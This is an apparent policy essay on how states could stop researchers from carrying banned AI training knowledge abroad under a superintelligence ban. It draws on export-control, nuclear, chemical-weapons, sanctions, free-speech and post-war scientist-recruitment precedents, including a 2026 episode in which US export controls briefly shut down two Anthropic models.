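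Twelve business organisations replied in a joint letter, described in the National Foreign Trade Council's *NFTC and CEE Critical of Advisory Committee Report on Deemed Exports* (2008). They agreed that the controls covered too much, but complained that the committee had not explained how to shorten the list. Without that, they argued, the loyalty checks would amount to Top Secret clearances for thousands of foreigners, applications would rise from about 1,000 a year to many thousands, and companies would move research abroad to avoid the delay. The organisations represented firms that wanted to hire foreigners with little paperwork, but their point about workload is persuasive because the committee had not designed the checks in detail.

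Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased* (2008) predicted a major overhaul. But in 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its existing nationality test into the regulation instead of adopting the committee's broader test of loyalty.

The committee's "small fields" would suit a superintelligence ban, because researchers can more easily tell when they need a licence if fewer methods require one. Its question about foreign sources would also be useful, since there is little point in licensing a training method that a non-participant state already has. The committee argued for openness mainly because it thought the United States gained more from joining the global creation of knowledge than from guarding its own. That argument would be weaker under a ban, because participant states would have agreed that some of that knowledge should not be created.

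### The exemption for AI chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. It chose not to require licences for Chinese citizens who worked on this technology in American companies. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) explains that officials thought the national security benefits of employing foreign talent outweighed the risk that some employees would send secrets to China. Companies that commented on the decision mostly agreed, and warned that a licence requirement would force out experienced staff.

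The inspector general did not dispute the choice but thought the government was doing too little about the risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied partly on companies to track what their foreign employees could see, and had no programme to check whether the companies did this well. It eventually agreed to take further steps, starting with more outreach to them.

This is the closest the United States has come to deciding whether to license access to knowledge of AI hardware inside its own companies, and it judged the drawbacks too great. A country that joined a superintelligence ban might decide differently, because the MIRI draft would already restrict improvements to AI chips, so companies would need fewer chip designers. The country would still want foreign experts for inspections and safety research, and some of them would need to know how the restricted methods work.

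### Citizens and people who already know

The deemed-export rule would do little to restrict the researchers who most worry supporters of a ban. It doesn't cover American citizens or permanent residents, who include many senior people at AI companies. It would not have covered Qian Xuesen either, because he was a permanent resident. The rule also works only before somebody learns a method, and thousands of people would already know the best methods when a ban began.

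Ordinary export controls do apply to citizens. An American who explains controlled technology to foreign colleagues abroad needs the same permission as a company that sends them a file. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001) quotes an older version of the regulations, which stated explicitly that applying "personal knowledge or technical experience" from the United States to situations abroad could count as a release. The bureau removed those words in 2016 because it thought the provisions on inspections and conversations already covered such cases.

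The deemed-export rule applies only when a release reveals controlled information. Engineers who take a job in a non-participant state can choose between experiments, correct a colleague's mistakes and work from published papers without revealing anything on the control list. The regulations mostly do not cover services, with exceptions such as the restrictions on Americans who help Chinese chip makers. Licensing can therefore protect a specific algorithm, but it is badly suited to controlling the judgement and tacit skill that may be a recruit's main value.

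A coalition could add the training methods it had banned to the rule's list, and change the nationality test to require a licence for sharing them with anyone from a non-participant state. A Chinese engineer in California would then need no licence if China had joined the ban. But nationality doesn't reliably predict who will move, and an American could still learn a method without a licence and later work in a non-participant state. To prevent this, the coalition would have to license access for everybody, as governments do with classified information.

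### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department tried to control exports of some finished AI models as well as chips. Its new rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10^26 operations or more (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025). Officials would normally approve exports to a list of favoured countries and refuse them elsewhere (ArentFox Schiff, *The Parting Blow*).

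The rule's threshold was a hundred times the MIRI draft's ceiling on training runs. Perkins Coie notes that the rule left out open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open one. It also exempted at least some deemed exports, so an American laboratory would not have needed a licence for every foreign employee who handled the weights. The rule restricted the export of model weights, but an engineer who remembered how the company had trained the model could still have left with that knowledge.

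Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the government had not formally removed the rule from the regulations by mid-2026.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

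The same administration then used export controls on AI models much more aggressively. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in hacking. The government had tested the model and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited by the Miami Herald. Another American company then told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards.

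On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before it gave any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented. Fortune (2026) reported that the licence requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

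The government relaxed the order in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, it removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick explaining that Anthropic had made "significant progress" with the government. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew all the controls on both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

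Mayer Brown doubts the original letter's legal basis. Export law covers information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter did not identify any item that required these models. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power. The letter also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to all non-Americans, including Canadians.

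The government's best answer is that the danger was real and urgent. If the safeguards had failed, foreign intelligence services could have used the models to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence supported this concern. The concern would more easily justify blocking certain countries than blocking all foreigners.

The courts may never fully consider the letter. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The case, No. 1:26-cv-02225, was pending on 30 June, when the letter's withdrawal gave the company most of what it wanted. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to a withdrawn order unless the government seems likely to repeat it.

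The episode shows how quickly a government could act against an AI company under a superintelligence ban. It took one letter. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Acting this quickly also makes mistakes likely. A restriction on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown within hours because Anthropic had no way to apply it to foreigners alone. A coalition that planned to license access by nationality would need laboratories to record who could see what and to test their access controls beforehand.

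The letter controlled the use of models, not knowledge of how to build them. Anthropic's foreign employees temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 but kept everything they had learned while developing it. Licensing access would therefore be most useful once AI systems do most of the research.

### Screening students before they arrive

Governments can also limit what foreigners learn by refusing them entry. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which began in 2007, requires many foreign postgraduates to get a certificate before they apply for a visa to study sensitive subjects, including artificial intelligence. The scheme was originally meant to keep knowledge out of programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The government later added advanced conventional weapons and extended the scheme to visiting researchers. British citizens are exempt, as are citizens of the United States, the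 European Union and several other allied countries.

The Foreign Office rejected more than 1,000 applicants in 2022, compared with 13 in 2016. British officials have therefore refused people much more readily than American officials did under the deemed-export rule. Applicants are probably easier to refuse at this stage because they have not yet moved and no employer depends on them.

In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student or exchange visas if they had ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which aims to put civilian research to military use. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by that September, and President Biden left the policy in place. The test depends mostly on where someone has studied or worked, so it can exclude a student whose research has nothing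 to do with weapons. Such policies can also discourage scientists they aren't meant to exclude, as later investigations of Chinese-born researchers did.

Entry checks would do little in the first years of a superintelligence ban, when the main concern would be researchers who were already trained. They could matter more after a decade, if non-participant states had few experts of their own and sent students abroad. However, participant states would by then have stopped teaching restricted methods, so these students would have less to learn.

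### Publication and freedom of speech

American export controls do not apply to published information. During the 2016 revision, one commenter objected to a loophole: posting technology on an obscure website could count as publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that such technology would be outside the regulations, although other laws apply to people who post information that isn't theirs. A superintelligence ban would have to change this exemption, because a researcher who published a banned training method would give it to every non-participant state at once.

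Removing the exemption would bring a ban into conflict with the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraint, which stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards.

The government temporarily won one such case. In 1979 The Progressive, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had worked out the design from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even if a private citizen thinks of it. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked the article because he feared that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. In September a newspaper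 printed a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

Supporters of a ban could argue that superintelligence is at least as dangerous as a hydrogen bomb, so a court should allow the same restriction. But no appeals court decided whether Warren was right. A paper on cheaper training methods would also be harder to connect to a particular disaster, since many such papers have uses in ordinary AI. And the injunction kept the information secret for only about six months.

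The encryption cases of the 1990s are closer to AI because they were about software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that source code like his was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, the process had no firm deadline, and applicants could not take a refusal to court. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became a binding precedent.

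Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter containing such code but needed a licence to export the same kind of code in electronic form. In 2000 a different appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech. It added that code also makes computers do things, and that the government may regulate this function if it has a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. It sent the case back to the lower court because the encryption rules had changed.

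Under the reasoning in Junger's case, the United States might be able to restrict working code for a banned training method. A plain-English paper describing the method would be harder to restrict because a computer cannot run it. A licensing requirement for publication would have the best chance of surviving in court if it covered a short, precise list of methods, required officials to decide within days or weeks, and let the author go to court quickly after a refusal.

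The government has more power over people who have agreed to secrecy. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an agreement that required Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, to submit his writings for review before publication. A participant state could require the same agreement from anyone who wanted access to research that the MIRI draft classifies as "Controlled", but could not easily require it from people who had already left the field.

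## Banning the work wherever the researcher goes

An engineer who joins a foreign laboratory can be very useful to it without revealing any controlled information, so a licensing rule may never apply. A conduct ban covers this case by forbidding the work itself. The engineer is still free to emigrate, travel and take any other job. The ban is hard to enforce because the engineer may be living in a country whose government wants the work to continue.

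### The chemical weapons model

The closest treaty precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Article VII, *National Implementation Measures*, requires each member state to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids the state to do. The state must also apply those laws to its citizens anywhere in the world. Under Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, for example, a British national who helps to develop a chemical weapon abroad can face life in prison in Britain. Members must also give each other legal assistance.

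The MIRI draft leaves each state to decide whether its duty to stop banned research covers citizens abroad. A superintelligence ban could settle that question with one sentence copied almost exactly from Article VII.

Getting every government to pass the necessary law would take much longer. In 1998 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, reviewed the laws that members had submitted and found only 18 that applied to citizens abroad. By 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, 166 of its 193 members had reported some implementing law, but only 130 had laws covering everything the organisation counts as an initial measure (OPCW, 2025). A similar delay would be more serious for AI, because if a participant state had no law covering its citizens abroad, they could leave and legally continue banned research.

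Chemists who want to avoid the Chemical Weapons Convention also have few places to go, because only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it. A superintelligence ban might start with dozens of non-participants.

A state outside the ban could shelter a researcher for years. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq chemicals for mustard gas in the 1980s. After Italian police arrested and released him in 1989, he fled to Baghdad and lived there until the American invasion of 2003, when he returned to the Netherlands. A Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005. Prosecutors used the law on war crimes because his sales came before the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they would also have had to wait for his return if they had charged him under laws required by the convention's Article VII.

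### Permits for nuclear help

The United States has long required its citizens to get permission before they help foreign nuclear programmes. The regulation, Part 810, applies to anyone under American jurisdiction who takes part, directly or indirectly, in producing plutonium or enriched uranium outside the country. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the rule applies wherever the person does the work.

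Part 810 covers skill as well as documents. The Department of Energy's *Continuing Obligations Under 10 CFR Part 810* (2018), a training course for people leaving nuclear jobs, warns that an informal conversation can count as assistance. So can teaching people to use equipment or interpret test results, even if they already have all the manuals. The deemed-export rule mostly doesn't cover this kind of help. Part 810 exempts public information and fundamental research, but private analysis of public information may still need permission. Under an AI rule with the same wording, a recruit who told a foreign laboratory which published training methods were worth trying could break the law.

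The regulation controls the help a person gives but leaves employers free to choose their staff. In the Federal Register (2015), the department wrote that one disputed provision was meant "to control technology transfers, not employment". An AI rule could make the same distinction and let a former frontier researcher join a hospital software company in a non-participant state.

The Department of Energy (2026) lists 51 destinations to which exporters can send most reactor technology without advance approval, although they must report those exports afterwards. Uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel need the energy secretary's specific approval for every country. The Department of Energy (2021) told Congress that the 15 specific approvals it gave in fiscal year 2020 took an average of nine months from the day the applicant had supplied all the information. A company planning a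 reactor can wait that long, but few job offers would stay open, so such a slow licence would work much like a ban for an individual researcher.

According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations* (2024), a wilful violation can lead to ten years in prison, or life if the person meant to injure the United States or aid a foreign nation. The department can also impose a civil fine of up to $112,131 for each violation, and it counts each day of a continuing violation separately. It gained this power recently, after its lawyers had advised that the old statute did not allow such fines.

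Enforcement has been much lighter than the penalties suggest. *Nuclear Commerce* (2014), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined the system. Energy officials said they had never taken formal action over a violation, and Justice officials knew of no prosecutions between 2008 and 2013. The Department of Energy relied mainly on reports from exporters and analysed fewer than a tenth of them in depth.

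Prosecutors then charged Allen Ho, a nuclear engineer and naturalised American citizen who consulted for a Chinese state-owned nuclear company. He recruited experts based in the United States to help the company design and make reactor components, and arranged their contracts, payments and trips to China. The conspiracy ran from 1997 to 2016, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*. Ho pleaded guilty and in 2017 received two years in prison and a $20,000 fine. CNN (2017) described the prosecution as rare.

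The arrangement therefore lasted 19 years before anyone was charged, although much of the evidence was in the United States. An engineer who had settled in China for good would be much harder to prosecute. Still, most nuclear engineers probably comply with the rule, because they usually work for companies that need the government's goodwill, so the small number of prosecutions does not prove that violations are common.

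### American engineers in Chinese chip factories

In October 2022 the United States applied the same idea to chips. The Commerce Department already required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting foreign weapons programmes. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, refugees, American companies and anyone in the country. K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) explains that from 12 October they also needed a licence for certain work that helped China develop or make advanced chips, even if no American product was involved.

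The rule is narrower than its reputation suggests, and Americans may still work for Chinese chip companies in roles it does not cover. *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to people who authorise a shipment or transfer, carry out the delivery, or service the equipment. They need a licence if they know the item will be used to develop or make chips at a Chinese company's advanced factory. For some tools and materials, they also need one if they do not know whether the factory is advanced. For certain chip-making machines, they need one for any delivery to China, whoever the user is. The rule exempts clerical staff, published information and fundamental research. Officials refuse licences by default, and the restriction has no end date. The maximum prison sentence for a wilful violation is 20 years, as for other export offences.

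Companies reacted within days. *Tech war*, by Pan, Cao and Qu, reported that the Dutch firm ASML told its American employees, including green card holders, to stop serving customers in China until further notice. ASML was still working out which factories the rule covered, so its order may have been broader than the law required. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing staff from China's leading maker of memory chips.

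These withdrawals are the best evidence that a conduct ban can work quickly. They happened without a trial, because the employers had a great deal to lose in the United States. A start-up in a non-participant state, with no customers or property in any participant state, would not have that reason to obey.

A year later the Commerce Department relaxed the rule. Mondaq quotes the department's aim of protecting security "without unduly undermining" Americans' ability to work for American and allied companies. An American employed by such a company no longer needs this licence, but one who does the same job for a Chinese company still does. Whether the work is legal therefore depends on where the employer is headquartered as well as on the engineer's nationality.

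Americans at Chinese companies had a harder choice. The South China Morning Post reported that dozens of US executives and scientists worked for listed Chinese chip firms. One of these firms, AMEC, a Shanghai maker of chip-making tools, announced that its operations were normal. But Zhang reported in *Tech war* that two American directors soon left its board for "personal reasons". Two US citizens, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, later gave up their positions as core technical staff, although Shen notes that they remained employees.

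AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, kept his job and changed his citizenship. He had spent two decades in Silicon Valley and become an American. The company's 2024 annual report listed him as Chinese again without giving a reason, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the Chinese technology site TMTPost. The rule on US persons is the obvious explanation. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports that Yin, then 82, planned to sell some of his shares to pay the taxes resulting from the change.

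So AMEC lost some American directors because of the rule but kept the person who probably knew the most. Its revenue roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, but this is only weak evidence that the rule failed, because Chinese chip makers that could no longer buy American tools had to buy Chinese ones. AMEC might have grown faster, or made better tools, if its American staff had stayed.

### Proposals to cover AI research

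In a May 2025 policy statement, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that the older rule on weapons support could also apply to AI training. According to A&O Shearman, US persons may need a licence for any contract, service or employment that they know may assist in training AI models for companies based in China. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* adds that the person must also know that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An American who trains an ordinary chatbot for Alibaba is therefore outside the rule. BIS warned violators of civil or criminal enforcement.

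This rule is a useful starting point for a country drafting a superintelligence ban because it already covers employment and applies abroad. Legislators would need to replace its military purpose with a treaty's definition of banned training, and its list of countries with a list of those that haven't joined the treaty.

Senator Josh Hawley proposed far broader restrictions in January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released its R1 model. His bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, would forbid US persons to do AI research or development in China, or to do it anywhere for or with a Chinese university, laboratory, company or government body. A separate clause would ban them from sending information about AI research to China or receiving it from there.

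The last of the bill's many definitions of AI is a catch-all that covers any "software, or process that uses computation" to determine outcomes, aid decisions, collect data or interact with people. An ordinary spreadsheet fits that description. An American epidemiologist who worked with a Beijing university on a program to forecast influenza would be breaking the law.

An individual could be fined up to $1 million, and would lose federal grants and contracts and be ineligible for federal financial assistance for five years. The bill sets no prison term for the research offence. It would, however, add the offence to the list of "aggravated felonies" that usually lead to deportation, so permanent residents could face worse consequences than citizens. The attorney general would write regulations to enforce the research ban, but the bill gives nobody the power to license exceptions.

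Under a broad definition, researchers cannot escape the law by renaming their work, and prosecutors don't have to argue about whether a method is advanced enough. But a law that covers nearly all computing leaves prosecutors to choose whom to charge, and it would stop much harmless work. The MIRI draft's category of restricted research is much narrower.

Congress has not passed Hawley's bill, which will lapse in January 2027. It would also be a poor fit for a ban that China had joined, because it restricts work with China whatever the work's purpose.

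### Former officials and designated experts

Other rules depend on what job somebody used to have. An American case shows why such a rule might be needed. In September 2021, prosecutors charged Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, who had all worked for American intelligence agencies or the armed forces. They had since become managers at a company in the United Arab Emirates that carried out hacking operations for the Emirati government, and had helped build tools that could break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything.

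No law at the time specifically barred former intelligence staff from such jobs. Prosecutors relied on computer-crime law and on weapons-export rules, which require a licence to provide military services to foreigners. The men agreed to pay about $1.7 million between them and accept a lifetime ban on security clearances. In return, the government agreed to drop the charges after three years if they complied. They avoided prison, and the United Arab Emirates had already been benefiting from their work since 2016.

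Congress responded in 2022 by requiring people who leave sensitive intelligence posts to wait 30 months before working on intelligence, military or security matters for a foreign government or a company it controls. A later amendment made the ban permanent for work on behalf of China, Russia and a few other countries. Officials can grant waivers, former staff must report relevant jobs, and a knowing violation can lead to five years in prison.

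Australia passed a stricter law in 2024, after reports that former Western military pilots were training Chinese ones. Former defence staff who work for a foreign military or government without permission can go to prison for up to 20 years. The government has exempted work for close allies such as the United States and Britain, and the minister can exempt groups of staff whose knowledge is not sensitive. A second offence covers any citizen or permanent resident who gives a foreign military certain kinds of training without permission, including civilian experts who never worked in defence.

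Countries normally extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both places, so participant states would need matching offences before they could reliably hand researchers over to each other. This issue arose in the case of Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine Corps pilot who moved to Australia, became a citizen in 2012 and later gave up his American citizenship. The United States accuses him of training Chinese military pilots in South Africa between 2010 and 2012 without a licence, which he denies. Australian police arrested him in 2022, and the attorney-general approved his extradition in December 2024. His lawyers argued that the alleged conduct was not a crime in Australia at the time.

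South Korea relies more on private contracts. Under a law that took effect in 2022, companies with designated strategic technologies, such as advanced chips, can name key experts and sign agreements with them that restrict moves to foreign competitors for a fixed period. The experts remain free to travel, but a company that fears a leak can ask the government for their records of entering and leaving the country.

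A case under an ordinary employment contract suggests how such agreements work in court. A memory-chip researcher left SK hynix in July 2022 after promising not to join a competitor for two years, then took a job at the American firm Micron. In early 2024 a Seoul court ordered the researcher to stop working there or pay 10 million won (about $7,500) a day. By then, less than five months of the two years remained, and Micron had already had the chance to learn what it most wanted to know.

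The method also depends on the employer having a commercial reason to sue. SK hynix wanted to protect its lead over Micron. If a superintelligence ban ended a company's frontier research, the company would have much less to protect and might not enforce its contracts, so the government would need the right to enforce them itself.

### Limits on teaching

The United Nations Security Council has restricted the teaching of certain subjects to people from two countries. In 2006, Resolution 1737 called on states to prevent specialised training of Iranians, "within their territories or by their nationals", in subjects that would help Iran to enrich uranium or build missiles to carry nuclear weapons. The resolution would therefore cover a British physicist teaching Iranians in Dubai as well as in London. The limits on training Iranians ended in January 2016 under the international nuclear agreement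 with Iran.

Britain, France and Germany used the "snapback" procedure of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal to restore the earlier UN resolutions in September 2025. Iran, Russia and China reject the move as invalid. Western governments therefore treat the resolutions' limits on training as in force, but the governments of Russian and Chinese professors do not.

The limits on North Korea are firmer. Resolution 2270 of March 2016 orders all states to prevent specialised training of North Koreans in subjects that could help the country's nuclear or missile programmes, including advanced physics, aerospace engineering and "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences". A second resolution that year added more subjects and suspended most scientific cooperation. Both remain in force, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored compliance. A superintelligence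 ban would have the same weakness if one member could shut down the body that monitored it.

The Council's limits bind governments, which must use their own laws against individuals. The United States, for instance, used its sanctions law to imprison Virgil Griffith, an American programmer who lived in Singapore, over a single conference visit. Griffith had asked the State Department for permission to attend a cryptocurrency conference in Pyongyang. It refused, but he went anyway in April 2019 and gave a talk. FBI agents arrested him in Los Angeles that November. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate sanctions, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison, which a court later cut to 56.

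Griffith's supporters said that the information in his talk was publicly available online. But the sanctions covered services to North Korea, so prosecutors did not have to prove that he had revealed a secret. They also had unusually good evidence, because he had discussed the trip with the FBI. An AI researcher who moved abroad to evade a ban would probably be more careful, and might never travel to a country where they could be arrested.

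### One researcher and four countries

Suppose a citizen of country A lives in country C, works remotely for a company in country B, and runs a banned training experiment on chips in country D. All of these countries except C have joined the prohibition.

| Country | Ground for acting | What it could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (citizenship) | The researcher is its citizen | Charge the researcher and make an arrest if they return | C won't hand the researcher over, and the evidence is in B and D |
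| B (employer) | The company hires, pays and directs the researcher from its territory | Prosecute the company and its managers, and stop the payments | The managers may say they did not know what the experiment was |
| C (residence) | The researcher works on its territory | Nothing under its own law, since the work is legal there | It has not joined the ban |
| D (chips) | The computation takes place on its territory | Shut off access, collect the records and prosecute a data-centre operator who knew | The operator may not be able to see what customers compute |

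B and D could stop this experiment without catching the researcher. They could also try to charge the researcher, because part of the offence took place on their territory, but they would have the same trouble making an arrest. A's law is useful mainly as a personal threat, which might deter the researcher from taking the job, or from looking for another after B and D had acted.

A's threat is credible only if its legislature has clearly stated that the offence applies to citizens abroad. Even then, A would probably have to wait to arrest the researcher, because C has no duty to extradite anyone for work that it considers legal, and many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens for any offence. A could ask other participants to arrest the researcher in transit, cancel the researcher's passport, or seize property at home. The threat might matter much more to a researcher with elderly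 parents in A than to one who has moved with a spouse and children.

The researcher could also become a citizen of C and renounce A's citizenship. Duggan's case suggests that this would not protect them from charges over earlier work, but A could no longer use their citizenship as grounds for banning later work. Yin's change of citizenship likewise freed him from the American chip rule, at least while he stayed outside the United States.

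A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring every participant to prosecute or extradite any suspect found on its territory. The UN Convention against Torture already requires this of its members for torture suspects of any nationality. Under such a treaty, a new passport would offer little protection outside C. But if the offence applied to everyone, a citizen of C who had only ever worked there, where the work was legal, could be arrested on holiday in A. C would surely object, and might detain A's citizens in return. A rule would be easier to defend if it covered only people who, when they acquired their knowledge, were citizens or residents of a participant state or worked on frontier AI in one.

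Prosecutors would still have to prove what the researcher did. D's records might show a large computation without identifying its purpose or the person who started it. B could supply payroll records and messages, and a duty of legal assistance like the one in Article VII would help A get them. The prosecutors would probably also need to show that the researcher knew the work was banned. The government agency that the MIRI draft would assign to keep in touch with researchers could help by warning them in writing, which would be good evidence that they knew.

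If the employer and the chips are also in C, then B and D can no longer intervene, and nearly all the evidence is in a country that won't share it. A may have only a published paper, a former colleague's testimony, or intelligence that it does not want to reveal in court. A conduct ban is hardest to enforce in this case, which is also where the coalition would most want it to work. The ban might still deter people who hope to return home one day.

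### Choosing whom to cover and for how long

The existing rules combine the same few choices in different ways.

| Rule | People covered | Duration | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Citizens of member states, and anyone on their territory | No end date | None for weapons work |
| Part 810 | People under American jurisdiction | No end date | General or specific approval |
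| Chip rule for US persons | Citizens, permanent residents and refugees, and anyone in the United States | As long as the status lasts | Licence, usually refused |
| Limit on US intelligence staff | People from sensitive posts | 30 months, or no end date for some countries | Waiver |
| Australian defence law | Former defence staff | No end date, unless the minister exempts a group | Authorisation |
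| South Korean contracts | Experts whom a company names | Period in the contract | Employer's consent |
| Hawley bill | Citizens, permanent residents and refugees | No end date | None for research |

A test based on citizenship would miss many of the people a coalition would worry about, although citizenship is easy to prove and international law clearly lets a state regulate its own citizens abroad. A US rule of this kind would not cover a Chinese engineer who left a San Francisco laboratory after their work visa expired, and China might not have joined the ban. Citizenship can also change. When the Department of Energy decides whether a foreigner may receive nuclear technology, it generally disregards any citizenship the person has formally renounced.

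Past employment is a better indication of what somebody knows than citizenship or residence, but it gives a state a weaker claim over a foreigner who has gone home. Consent would strengthen that claim, so a laboratory could require everyone who joined permitted but monitored research to sign an agreement, enforceable by the government, not to do banned work anywhere. For people who had left the field before the ban, a legislature would have to rely on citizenship or residence instead.

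The right duration depends on how much the rule forbids. Thirty months would be too short for a ban on the most dangerous research, because the researcher's knowledge might still be current when it ended. An open-ended ban on that research is fairly easy to justify, because few people think a chemist should be allowed to make nerve gas after a few years. A rule against taking any job at an AI company in a non-participant state would be much more burdensome, since it would exclude people from lawful jobs. It should last only a short time, if a government adopts it at all.

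The MIRI draft separates "Banned" from "Controlled" research, which suggests offering licences only for controlled work. A licence would let a government approve a safety project abroad and refuse a risky one, provided the government answered quickly. Part 810 shows that this is possible for simple questions. The Department of Energy says it normally tells people within 30 days whether they can use a general authorisation, whereas a specific approval took nine months in 2020. A researcher with a job offer could wait a month and know before moving whether accepting the job would be a crime.

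## Recruiting and paying scientists so that rivals cannot have them

A conduct ban is hard to enforce against a researcher who lives in a country that refuses to extradite them. A job offer can reach the same person anywhere, without the help of courts or border guards. Denial recruitment, or hiring scientists to keep them from a rival, restricts people less than the other limits do if they are free to refuse, but many of the scientists recruited this way after the Second World War were not.

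### The contest for German scientists

The United States began looking for Germany's scientists before the war ended. The Alsos mission, which the US Army set up in 1943, followed Allied troops through Italy, France and Germany to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that the Germans were far behind. The mission then spent much of its effort preventing other countries from obtaining scientists and materials. In April 1945 its members hurried into a part of south-western Germany that France was about to occupy, dismantled an experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch and detained physicists who had worked on it. They also removed about 1,100 tons of uranium ore from Stassfurt, in what would become the Soviet zone.

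In the second half of 1945, Britain held ten German scientists, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, without charge at Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence had hidden microphones. The scientists returned to western Germany in January 1946. The Allies had kept them from the Soviet Union without ever employing them.

Operation Paperclip offered foreign specialists jobs in the United States. *Physicists as reparations* (Hagmann, 2023) explains that American officials had two aims. The first, which they called "exploitation", was to catch up in fields where Germany was ahead. The second, "denial", was to keep specialists out of Soviet hands, and it became more important to them as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Between May 1945 and December 1952, 642 foreign specialists entered the United States under Paperclip and related programmes. Other counts, which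 cover a longer period, exceed 1,600.

The denial lists grew to include people with no obvious connection to weapons. A top-secret memorandum of 1949 named Austrians whose return to Austria "should be forestalled at all costs", because Vienna lay inside the Soviet zone. The list included Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli, none of whom had worked on weapons for Germany. The CIA's *Conversation with Mr. Park Armstrong, Department of State* (1951) explicitly calls Project 63, a successor to Paperclip, a denial programme.

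Hiring scientists to keep them from rivals also brought in recruits whom few employers wanted. Editha Karl-Kroupa, a chemist who specialised in radioactive elements, arrived in New York in June 1953. Most government laboratories were not interested in her or expected trouble over her security clearance. Officials wrote to more than twenty companies while she waited in a hotel, in military custody. She started work at Monsanto the following January.

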